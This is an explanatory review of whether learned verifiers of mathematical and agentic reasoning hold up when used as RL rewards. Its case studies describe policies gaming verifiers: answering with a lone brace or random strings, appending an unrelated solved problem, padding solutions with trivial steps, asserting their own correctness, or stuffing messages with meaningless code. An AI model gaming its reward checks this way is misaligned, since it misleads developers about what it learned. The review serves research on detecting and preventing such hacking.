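# Whether learned verifiers of reasoning survive optimization by the policy they train

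## What is a learned verifier, and what does it mean to optimize against one?

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, that scores the reasoning or answers of another language model. Developers can sample several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use the score as a reward to train the answering model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A verifier learns from a limited set of examples and makes mistakes, so a rising score can mean that the policy reasons better or that it produces more outputs that the verifier scores too highly.

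*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) described an early learned verifier, built at OpenAI, and GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times two dozen is 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 divided by 16, or 6.

### The training loop

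Reinforcement learning on such problems repeats one cycle. The policy samples several solutions to a question, the verifier scores each of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the higher-scoring solutions become more probable. Then the changed policy samples again. A widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO converts each score into an "advantage", a measure of how the solution compares with the others in its group:

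$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of solutions sampled for the question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), $r_i$ is the score of solution $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes the words in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the words in solutions with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy.

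The table applies the formula to four attempts at the cookie problem, first with a program that only checks whether the final answer is 6, then with a learned verifier. The attempts and the learned verifier's scores are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Answer check | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 dozen is 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.46 |
| B: 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.3 | −0.73 |
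| C: 8 dozen is 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.6 | +0.37 |
| D: 8 dozen is 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −1.10 |

The answer check reinforces B, which reaches the right answer by luck after nonsensical reasoning, as strongly as A. The learned verifier gives B a lower score but misses the error at the end of C, so the update makes C more likely. Only score differences within a group matter. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave every advantage unchanged, so a verifier that overscores every solution by the same amount does no harm here, but one that ranks a bad solution above others in its group does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

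### Kinds of verifier

The answer check in the table is a rule-based verifier, a program that applies fixed rules. Other rule-based verifiers run code against tests or check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A learned verifier instead learns from examples how to judge a solution. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a model to predict the probability that a solution is correct. They acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, so they would have labelled a solution like B "correct" in their training set.

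Verifiers also differ in their inputs. Some receive the reference answer along with the response and decide whether the two agree, for example whether "half a dozen each" matches 6. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to do this in subjects where rules of equivalence are hard to write. Other verifiers must judge the solution without a reference. Cobbe and colleagues' model did this after training, when it received only the problem and a candidate solution.

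An outcome verifier gives one score to a whole solution. A process verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step. In solution C, for example, it should score the step "8 dozen is 96" high and the final division low. In the process version of GRPO, each word's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the step it belongs to and all later steps. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step scores give the policy denser feedback and show where a solution went wrong, but they come from a learned model, which brings biases and can be exploited. Most of the evidence that step labels help comes from using verifiers to select among solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a reward model trained on step labels was better at picking the best of 500 solutions than models trained on outcome labels, at every training set size. No policy was trained against any of the models in that comparison.

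Finally, verifiers differ in the form of their verdict. A discriminative verifier outputs a number directly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives its score for step $t$ as $r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to that step, $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A generative verifier writes a critique and then a judgement, and its score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no". Writing a critique lets the verifier use more computation on hard cases. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that with such verifiers, the share of GSM8K problems solved by best-of-N selection rose from 73% to 93.4%.

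These properties can occur in any combination. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier of mathematical proofs that needs no reference solution and gives one outcome score to the whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They then used this score as the reward for a proof-writing policy.

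### Why use a learned verifier at all

A learned verifier is probably an unnecessary risk for the cookie problem, because a program can check the answer. Rules work well where an answer has one obvious form, but they fail more often as the number of possible forms grows. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, with a precision of at least 0.99. But they recognized only 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and 35 to 58% in general science.

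Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied answers that are matrices, equations or piecewise functions, which people can write in many equivalent ways. They collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a common rule-based checker, disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model acting as judge. o3 matched the human labels in 94.05% of them. This is strong evidence about cases where the two checkers disagree, but it doesn't measure the mistakes they share. o3's flexibility can also make it too lenient. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which o3 credits an answer set that is only partly correct.

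Proofs are harder to check because a proof in ordinary prose has no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues add that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, since a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *QED-Nano* (2026) likewise trains a small proof-writing model on scores from a model grader. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that when no answer parser, test suite or proof checker can decide whether an output is correct, the grader's errors become part of the objective. The same is true in medicine and open-ended writing, where developers have extended this kind of training by using model judges and written grading criteria.

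### How far optimization moves a policy

Optimization pressure is how far selection or training shifts outputs toward whatever the verifier scores highly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. It is the average, over outputs of the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier that policy makes the output than the starting policy did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Many training methods subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its start:

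$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this objective $x$ is the question, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting policy, $r(x,y)$ the verifier's score, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over responses drawn from $\pi$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence, and $\beta$ a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the form is the same whether the reward reflects human preference or correctness. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact expression:

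$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the evidence is faulty, the update is faulty in proportion.

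Suppose a fifth solution to the cookie problem, E, gives the answer 7 and ends by assuring the reader that every step is correct. Suppose also that the verifier scores E 1.0, because such assurances accompanied correct work in its training data, and scores solution A 0.9. The starting policy writes E a thousand times less often than A, but under the optimal policy the ratio of E to A grows by a factor of $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is 2.7 and E remains rare. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 22,000, and the policy writes E roughly 22 times as often as A. The verifier is the same in both cases, and a test of it on samples from the starting policy would rarely include E.

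Best-of-N sampling applies pressure without any training: draw N responses from the starting policy and keep the one the verifier scores highest. Researchers long took its KL divergence from the starting policy to equal $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;\le\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

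with $\pi^{(N)}$ standing for the distribution of the selected response. For N = 8 the bound is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats; for N = 32 it is 3.47 − 0.97, or 2.50 nats. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the same one hardly ever turns up twice among the N, which is normal for long solutions. It can also be far off. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

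The logarithm means that best-of-N applies mild pressure, but large samples still reach rare outputs. If the starting policy writes E once in 2,500 attempts, E appears in about 0.3% of samples of 8 and in 98% of samples of 10,000, and it is selected whenever no other output in the sample scores higher. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a similar decline occurred when the share of problems solved rose as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then started to fall. They attributed the fall to solutions that fool the verifier.

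### True reward and reward hacking

The true reward is the measure of correctness that the verifier stands in for. Experimenters have to choose it, and they get it from an answer key, human experts or a more trusted judge. Solution B to the cookie problem earns the true reward if all that is required is a final answer of 6. If the reasoning must be valid, B is a false positive, meaning a response that the checker accepts but should have rejected.

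Reward hacking occurs when the verifier's reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Definitions vary in strictness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two policies in opposite orders, and they prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant. Practically every verifier is hackable by that standard, so it is more useful to ask how soon and how badly a verifier fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only for a policy whose true reward ends up below that of the policy it started from. If accuracy climbs from 40% to 60% and then slides to 50% while the verifier's score keeps climbing, the slide is reward hacking in the broader sense but not under the *Correlated Proxies*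 definition, since accuracy is still above 40%. The broader sense suits a study of verifiers better because it captures the point where the score stops tracking correctness, which in this example is 60%.

The standard measurement of this pattern is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses. Then they optimized against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, with N as high as 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10 nats). In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta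 d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not raise the gold reward that a policy reached at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so divergence cannot be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. Their rewards concerned how well a response follows instructions, and their gold judge was itself a model, so the curves may not hold for verifiers of reasoning. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)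 points to the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and policies have exploited learned verifiers of reasoning in several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey.

It is hard to tell from the usual tests whether a better-trained verifier escapes this pattern. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. If that held in general, a fixed test on responses collected beforehand would be enough. But their reward models all learned in the same way and differed only in size and amount of data, so the finding may not apply to a training method that targets one known weakness. For example, developers could train the cookie verifier on thousands of solutions with a botched last division. It would then catch C and do better on any fixed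 test that contains such slips, but still give E a score of 1.0. Gupta and Joshi report that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, and conclude that accuracy measured before training reveals little about robustness during it. Each method of training a verifier therefore has to be checked for whether it reduces the errors a policy finds during optimization, as well as errors on fixed data.

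## What happens when a policy is trained against an ordinary learned verifier?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on mathematics, programming and logic with rule-based rewards. The developers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they avoided learned reward models for these subjects because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the models takes computation and complicates the work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

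The case DeepSeek documented involved another kind of reward, a learned helpfulness score used on general conversation. In one training run, this score kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. But a helpfulness model isn't trained to check reasoning, so its failure is weak evidence about how long a reasoning verifier would last.

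### An answer checker that improved and then failed

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained one policy against several verifiers and compared the outcomes. Each verifier receives the reference answer and only has to decide whether the policy's final answer matches it, which is about the easiest task a learned verifier can have.

The rule-based checkers they tested had the usual weakness of rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult set of problems, the weakest checker recognized only 78% of correct answers. Recall fell as the models writing the answers became stronger, because the rules misjudged answers to complex problems that only strong models can solve.

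Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a program checks each answer and a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rechecks those the program rejects. The model can restore correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones, and it cannot reverse the program's acceptances. They trained the policy, the base model Qwen2.5-7B, on the DeepscaleR mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the program alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained models with both kinds of reward, and found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers in the training data were hard to check.

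To make the small model a better verifier, Huang and colleagues collected solutions to 1,000 problems, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each one was correct, and sampled the small model's judgements of the same solutions. They then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test set of answers that the program had rejected, the small model's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

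To see whether this improvement lasted, they sampled the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge them, which gave what they call the oracle reward. The fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's reward surged, the oracle reward fell steeply and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples, and the fall in benchmark accuracy is consistent with its judgments.

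The failure recurred on two other sets of training problems. The table shows the accuracy of the trained policies and includes results for general-verifier, a fine-tuned generative verifier from another team. The first two rows are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks. The third row covers general science, using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions on which the policy scored 36.4% before training.

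| Training problems | Program only | Hybrid with general-verifier | Hybrid with the fine-tuned small model | When the latter's reward left the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% | about iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | iteration 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% | about iteration 200 |

The mathematics figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate how much performance a developer would lose by trusting the verifier's reward and continuing to train. In general science, the policy performed about as well after training as before.

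The exploits were crude. One problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, and the policy answered with a single "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier interpreted this as the set {0.3}, treated a one-element set as equivalent to its element, and accepted the answer. In the other common exploit, the policy produced a long string of random characters. The verifier copied the string into its reasoning and declared the two answers equivalent without comparing them. The answers in the fixed test came from models' real attempts at the problems, so few were likely to trigger either mistake.

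### Planted exploits and discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers by pairing 471 DeepscaleR problems with 13 types of worthless answers, including stray symbols, random characters, hidden web-page comments and bare assurances that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model without verifier training, accepted 78% of the answers that only claimed to be right and gave a vague justification. Fine-tuning made the hybrid's small verifier easier to fool, raising its average acceptance rate from 12.3% to 18.8%.

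Two discriminative verifiers from the xVerify family accepted just 0.1% and 0.4% of the planted answers. Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations. A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and the wording of an answer can steer that text, as the brace did. Training on a plain choice between correct and incorrect may also teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant features. Their experiment can't rule out other explanations, because the xVerify models come from another team and differ in training as well as output format. Some generative models also accepted few planted answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general-purpose model, accepted only 1.2%, so writing out a judgement doesn't by itself make a verifier easy to fool.

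They then used the larger xVerify model in the hybrid and trained the policy against it on DeepscaleR. At every reported checkpoint up to iteration 550, the verifier's reward was within 0.004 of the oracle reward. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 6.9% at iteration 50 to 21.7% at the end. This was slightly above the best result with any other verifier they trained against on DeepscaleR.

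That run was long, with 8,192 sampled solutions per iteration and about 4.5 million in all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, used about 5.3 million over 10,400 much smaller steps. But the run stopped only 100 iterations after the point at which the fine-tuned verifier had failed, and collapse can come late. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that was rewarded according to a model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions. The experimenters deliberately kept training long after accuracy had improved and levelled off. Eventually accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions with increasingly formulaic reasoning. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The xVerify result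 is therefore good evidence that a discriminative checker lasts longer than the fine-tuned generative one, but it can't show that the checker will last indefinitely.

### A learned verifier that beat ground truth

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) provide the main counterexample to DeepSeek's "inevitably" in *ScalePRM*. Their verifier works without a reference answer, which is harder than matching answers. To make training data, they sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times, step by step. For each solution, they took the majority verdict on each step and kept one written check that agreed with the majority throughout. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 of these checks. The resulting generative PRM explains and judges each step, then gives a yes or no on the whole solution.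 They kept it fixed while training a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against it with GRPO.

When the reward was the verifier's final yes or no, the policy learned to exploit it within 50 to 100 steps by attempting the problem and then appending an unrelated one that it could solve. One AIME problem asks how many minutes a woman's walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues removed the exploit with format rules that give a solution no reward unless it has exactly one marked answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer.

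They also tried to reward individual steps. One version of the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

for solutions that satisfied the format rules. Here $n$ is the number of steps in the solution, $k$ is the number that the verifier marks correct, and $y$ is 1 if its final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The policy responded by cutting simple operations into many small steps. A failed solution with one bad step in four earns 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.30, and the same solution with 16 trivial correct steps added earns 0.4 × 19/20, or 0.38. A problem that took the policy 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on, with no change in the method or the answer.

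Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps in the solution. A correct step in a ten-step solution then earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step could earn 1, and the policy stopped dividing its solutions into steps. Both exploits appeared with rewards that had no penalty for the number of steps. The version behind the paper's main result avoids the problem by not rewarding individual steps. The verifier still judges each step before it reaches a verdict, but the policy receives 1 for a yes verdict in the right format and 0 otherwise.

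With that reward the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, most of them competition mathematics, compared with 43.9% when it was trained on ground-truth answers. Those figures rest on one attempt per problem, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises that score by more than three points. But the margin is almost the same in the results for 16 attempts per problem, 45.2% against 41.4%. Random rewards brought no improvement, so not just any reward would have helped this policy.

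It is less clear how training with a learned verifier could beat training with the ground-truth answers it replaces. Rahman and colleagues credit the verifier's written explanations, which they say provide richer feedback. But the policy never sees the explanations. It gets only a 0 or a 1, as it does from an answer key, so the gain has to come from which solutions earn the 1. The verifier may withhold reward from bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it may accept correct answers that the ground-truth checker rejects. The training problems came from Skywork-OR1, the mathematics dataset on which Huang and colleagues had found that rule-based checkers had the lowest recall. Their hybrid of a rule-based checker and general-verifier also beat the rule-based checker alone by 1.9 points there. Part of the 3.5-point margin could therefore reflect a weak answer checker.

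The verifier also had a large advantage over the policy. It was twice the policy's size and was trained on labels from a model more than four times the policy's size. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the labelling with a 14-billion-parameter model, the resulting verifier scored 2.4 points lower on a fixed test, but they report no reinforcement learning with it. Their solutions were also short, at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero could use up to 65,536. Length probably matters, because in one of their experiments the verifier marked few steps as wrong once solutions grew long.

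More importantly, the researchers found the exploits by checking accuracy on problems with known answers, since the verifier's reward rises in the same way whether the policy is learning mathematics or appending matrix problems. Without the format rules, a simpler verifier that output only a final yes or no appeared to work for 400 steps before the policy exploited it. Developers who use learned verifiers because they have no answer key would need another way to notice exploits, such as having experts read samples. *ScalePRM* does refute the claim that process rewards inevitably fail, but it supports the narrower conclusion that a small policy can benefit from a stronger verifier in mathematics after researchers have found and closed the loopholes in the reward.

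### One extra check in Gaia2

A similar repair worked outside mathematics. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that use email, calendars and other applications on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list. Rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges whether free text is equivalent to the reference.

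When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it on the search tasks. These tasks need only one such action, the message that reports the answer, so the agent had few other checks to pass. It filled the message with increasingly complex code, mostly nested conditions that never produced an answer, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a check on the message's style to every task and saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments. They give no training curves or run lengths for those experiments, so it's hard to say how much optimization pressure the repaired verifier withstood.

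On 450 hand-labelled trajectories, the verifier's precision was 99%, compared with 53% for a plain language-model judge given the same criteria. Froger and colleagues don't say whether the 99% is for the verifier before or after the repair, so the case doesn't establish that a policy exploited a verifier with that precision. Still, a high score on these trajectories would not rule out the exploit, because they came from agents running the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

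### Fixed-test scores and survival

Huang and colleagues evaluated four of the verifiers they studied on a fixed test, against the planted exploits, and in reinforcement learning on DeepscaleR, so the three sets of results can be compared. The fixed-test columns again cover only answers that the program had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | All planted exploits accepted | Stray symbols accepted | Random characters accepted | Exploited in training |
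|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.1% | No |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

Accuracy on a fixed test did not predict which of the four verifiers would survive training. The least accurate, a small model, survived, but its fine-tuned version failed despite being more accurate. The two most accurate verifiers also survived, so higher accuracy does not make a verifier fragile. The planted exploits were a better guide, because the verifier that accepted the most of them was the one that failed. But they did not predict how it would fail. It accepted random characters about half as often as the small model had before fine-tuning, yet random characters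 became one of the policy's two main exploits. Researchers pick a random string once for the test, while a policy can try millions of outputs and repeat the ones that work.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the untuned model survived because their policy was too weak to find the model's flaws. They did not test this with a stronger policy, and four verifiers are too few to show what predicts survival.

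*ScalePRM* shows a similar mismatch. Rahman and colleagues compared their verifier with a version that judges each step without giving an explanation. The version without explanations had a higher F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) on ProcessBench, a fixed test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, at 67.5 against 65.7. But it worked less well as a reward, and the policy trained on it averaged 44.1%, compared with 47.4% for the policy trained on the verifier that gives explanations. Both versions beat GPT-4o's 61.9 on ProcessBench, yet without the format rules the policy drove both to a perfect reward within 100 training steps.

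## What do verifiers learn in place of correctness?

A verifier may do well on a fixed test by responding to features that usually accompany sound reasoning, such as orderly steps and a confident conclusion, without checking the reasoning itself. This is possible because many different rules give the right verdict on ordinary solutions.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples of this problem from many parts of machine learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier that has learned to detect grass may reliably recognize cows in pastures but fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

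"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simple demonstration in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so no test on similar pictures could reveal which of them the network was using. Likewise, a fixed test can't reveal which features a verifier uses if the test solutions resemble its training data.

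More data of the same kind rarely helps. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain shortcuts, and that a network trained with the usual loss tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. They also connect shortcuts with reward hacking, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. With a learned verifier the two problems combine, because the policy can earn reward by exploiting the verifier's shortcuts.

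The closest precedent for reasoning verifiers comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were accepting any conclusion whose words all appeared in the premise. A model using that rule would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would wrongly infer the same conclusion from "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

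McCoy and colleagues then wrote test sentences on which this rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer. Four models that did well on the ordinary test set were right less than 10% of the time in most of these cases, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the best known of the four, scored 84% on the ordinary test.

Adding 30,000 examples built like the test sentences, about 8% of the size of the training set, mostly fixed the problem. To test whether the models had only memorized the sentence patterns, the researchers retrained them with some patterns left out. BERT handled several of the missing patterns, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do support their conclusions, probably because most of the passive sentences left in its training set did not. BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another, and training pairs meant to remove shortcuts from verifiers carry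 the same risk.

### Why ordinary solutions teach shortcuts

Models tend to ramble or contradict themselves on problems they can't solve, so fluent, well-formatted solutions are more often right, and a verifier can gain accuracy by recognizing them. *RRM* (2024) notes that if 80% of the preferred responses in a training set are longer than their rivals, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens.

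A verifier trained on step labels can learn an even simpler shortcut, which is to approve every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined PRM800K, the set of human step labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Only 14.2% of its full solutions are correct, but 73.1% of its steps are, because a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first error. A verifier that approved every step would therefore agree with almost three quarters of the labels.

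Some PRMs are lenient. On PRMBench, a fixed test of step judgements, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues blame the imbalance in the labels and a training loss that treats each step separately. GenPRM, a generative verifier, is an exception in their figures, catching 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

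A verifier can also learn something other than correctness because of how developers label its training data. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Qwen team's first attempt to avoid human labelling. The team had a model finish each partial solution eight times and marked the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so this method labels some wrong steps correct. It measures whether success is still possible after a step rather than whether the step is valid.

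The table compares PRMs that the team trained on labels from three sources. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks, and ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts to finish the solution | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
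| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM that was worst at finding errors was the best, by a small margin, at picking solutions with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that policies often reach right answers through flawed steps, and a best-of-N test that checks only answers favours a verifier that tolerates those flaws. They also found that in a large share of solutions, several existing PRMs scored the final-answer step lowest, which showed that these PRMs had drifted from judging steps towards judging the answer. To train the PRM they released, they kept only solutions for which the attempts and a language-model judge gave the same location for the error.

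Verifiers may also learn to favour familiar reasoning in place of correct reasoning. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) prompted general-purpose language models to judge their own and each other's solutions on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. They did not study models trained as verifiers, which may have lost some of this preference.

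### Scoring solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to four open verifiers trained for mathematics to find out which parts the verifiers used. Two were PRMs from the Skywork series, and two were Llama models, one trained on outcomes and one on steps. The researchers deleted the question, half of the steps, or every step except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones.

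In detailed tests of the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed the scores least, while reducing the solution to its boxed answer changed them most. Of the changes to the question, replacing its numbers had the largest effect, especially on the school problems in GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether the verifiers could still choose good solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when the verifier chooses among N solutions. The Skywork models judged solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama models judged solutions from a weak 1-billion-parameter one.

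| Verifier | N | No verifier | Intact input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome verifier, 8 billion | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama PRM, 8 billion | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Skywork rows are weak evidence about the effect of the question, because even the intact verifier added only two or three points. In the more informative Llama rows, the outcome verifier raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 without it, so about 70% of its benefit did not depend on the question.

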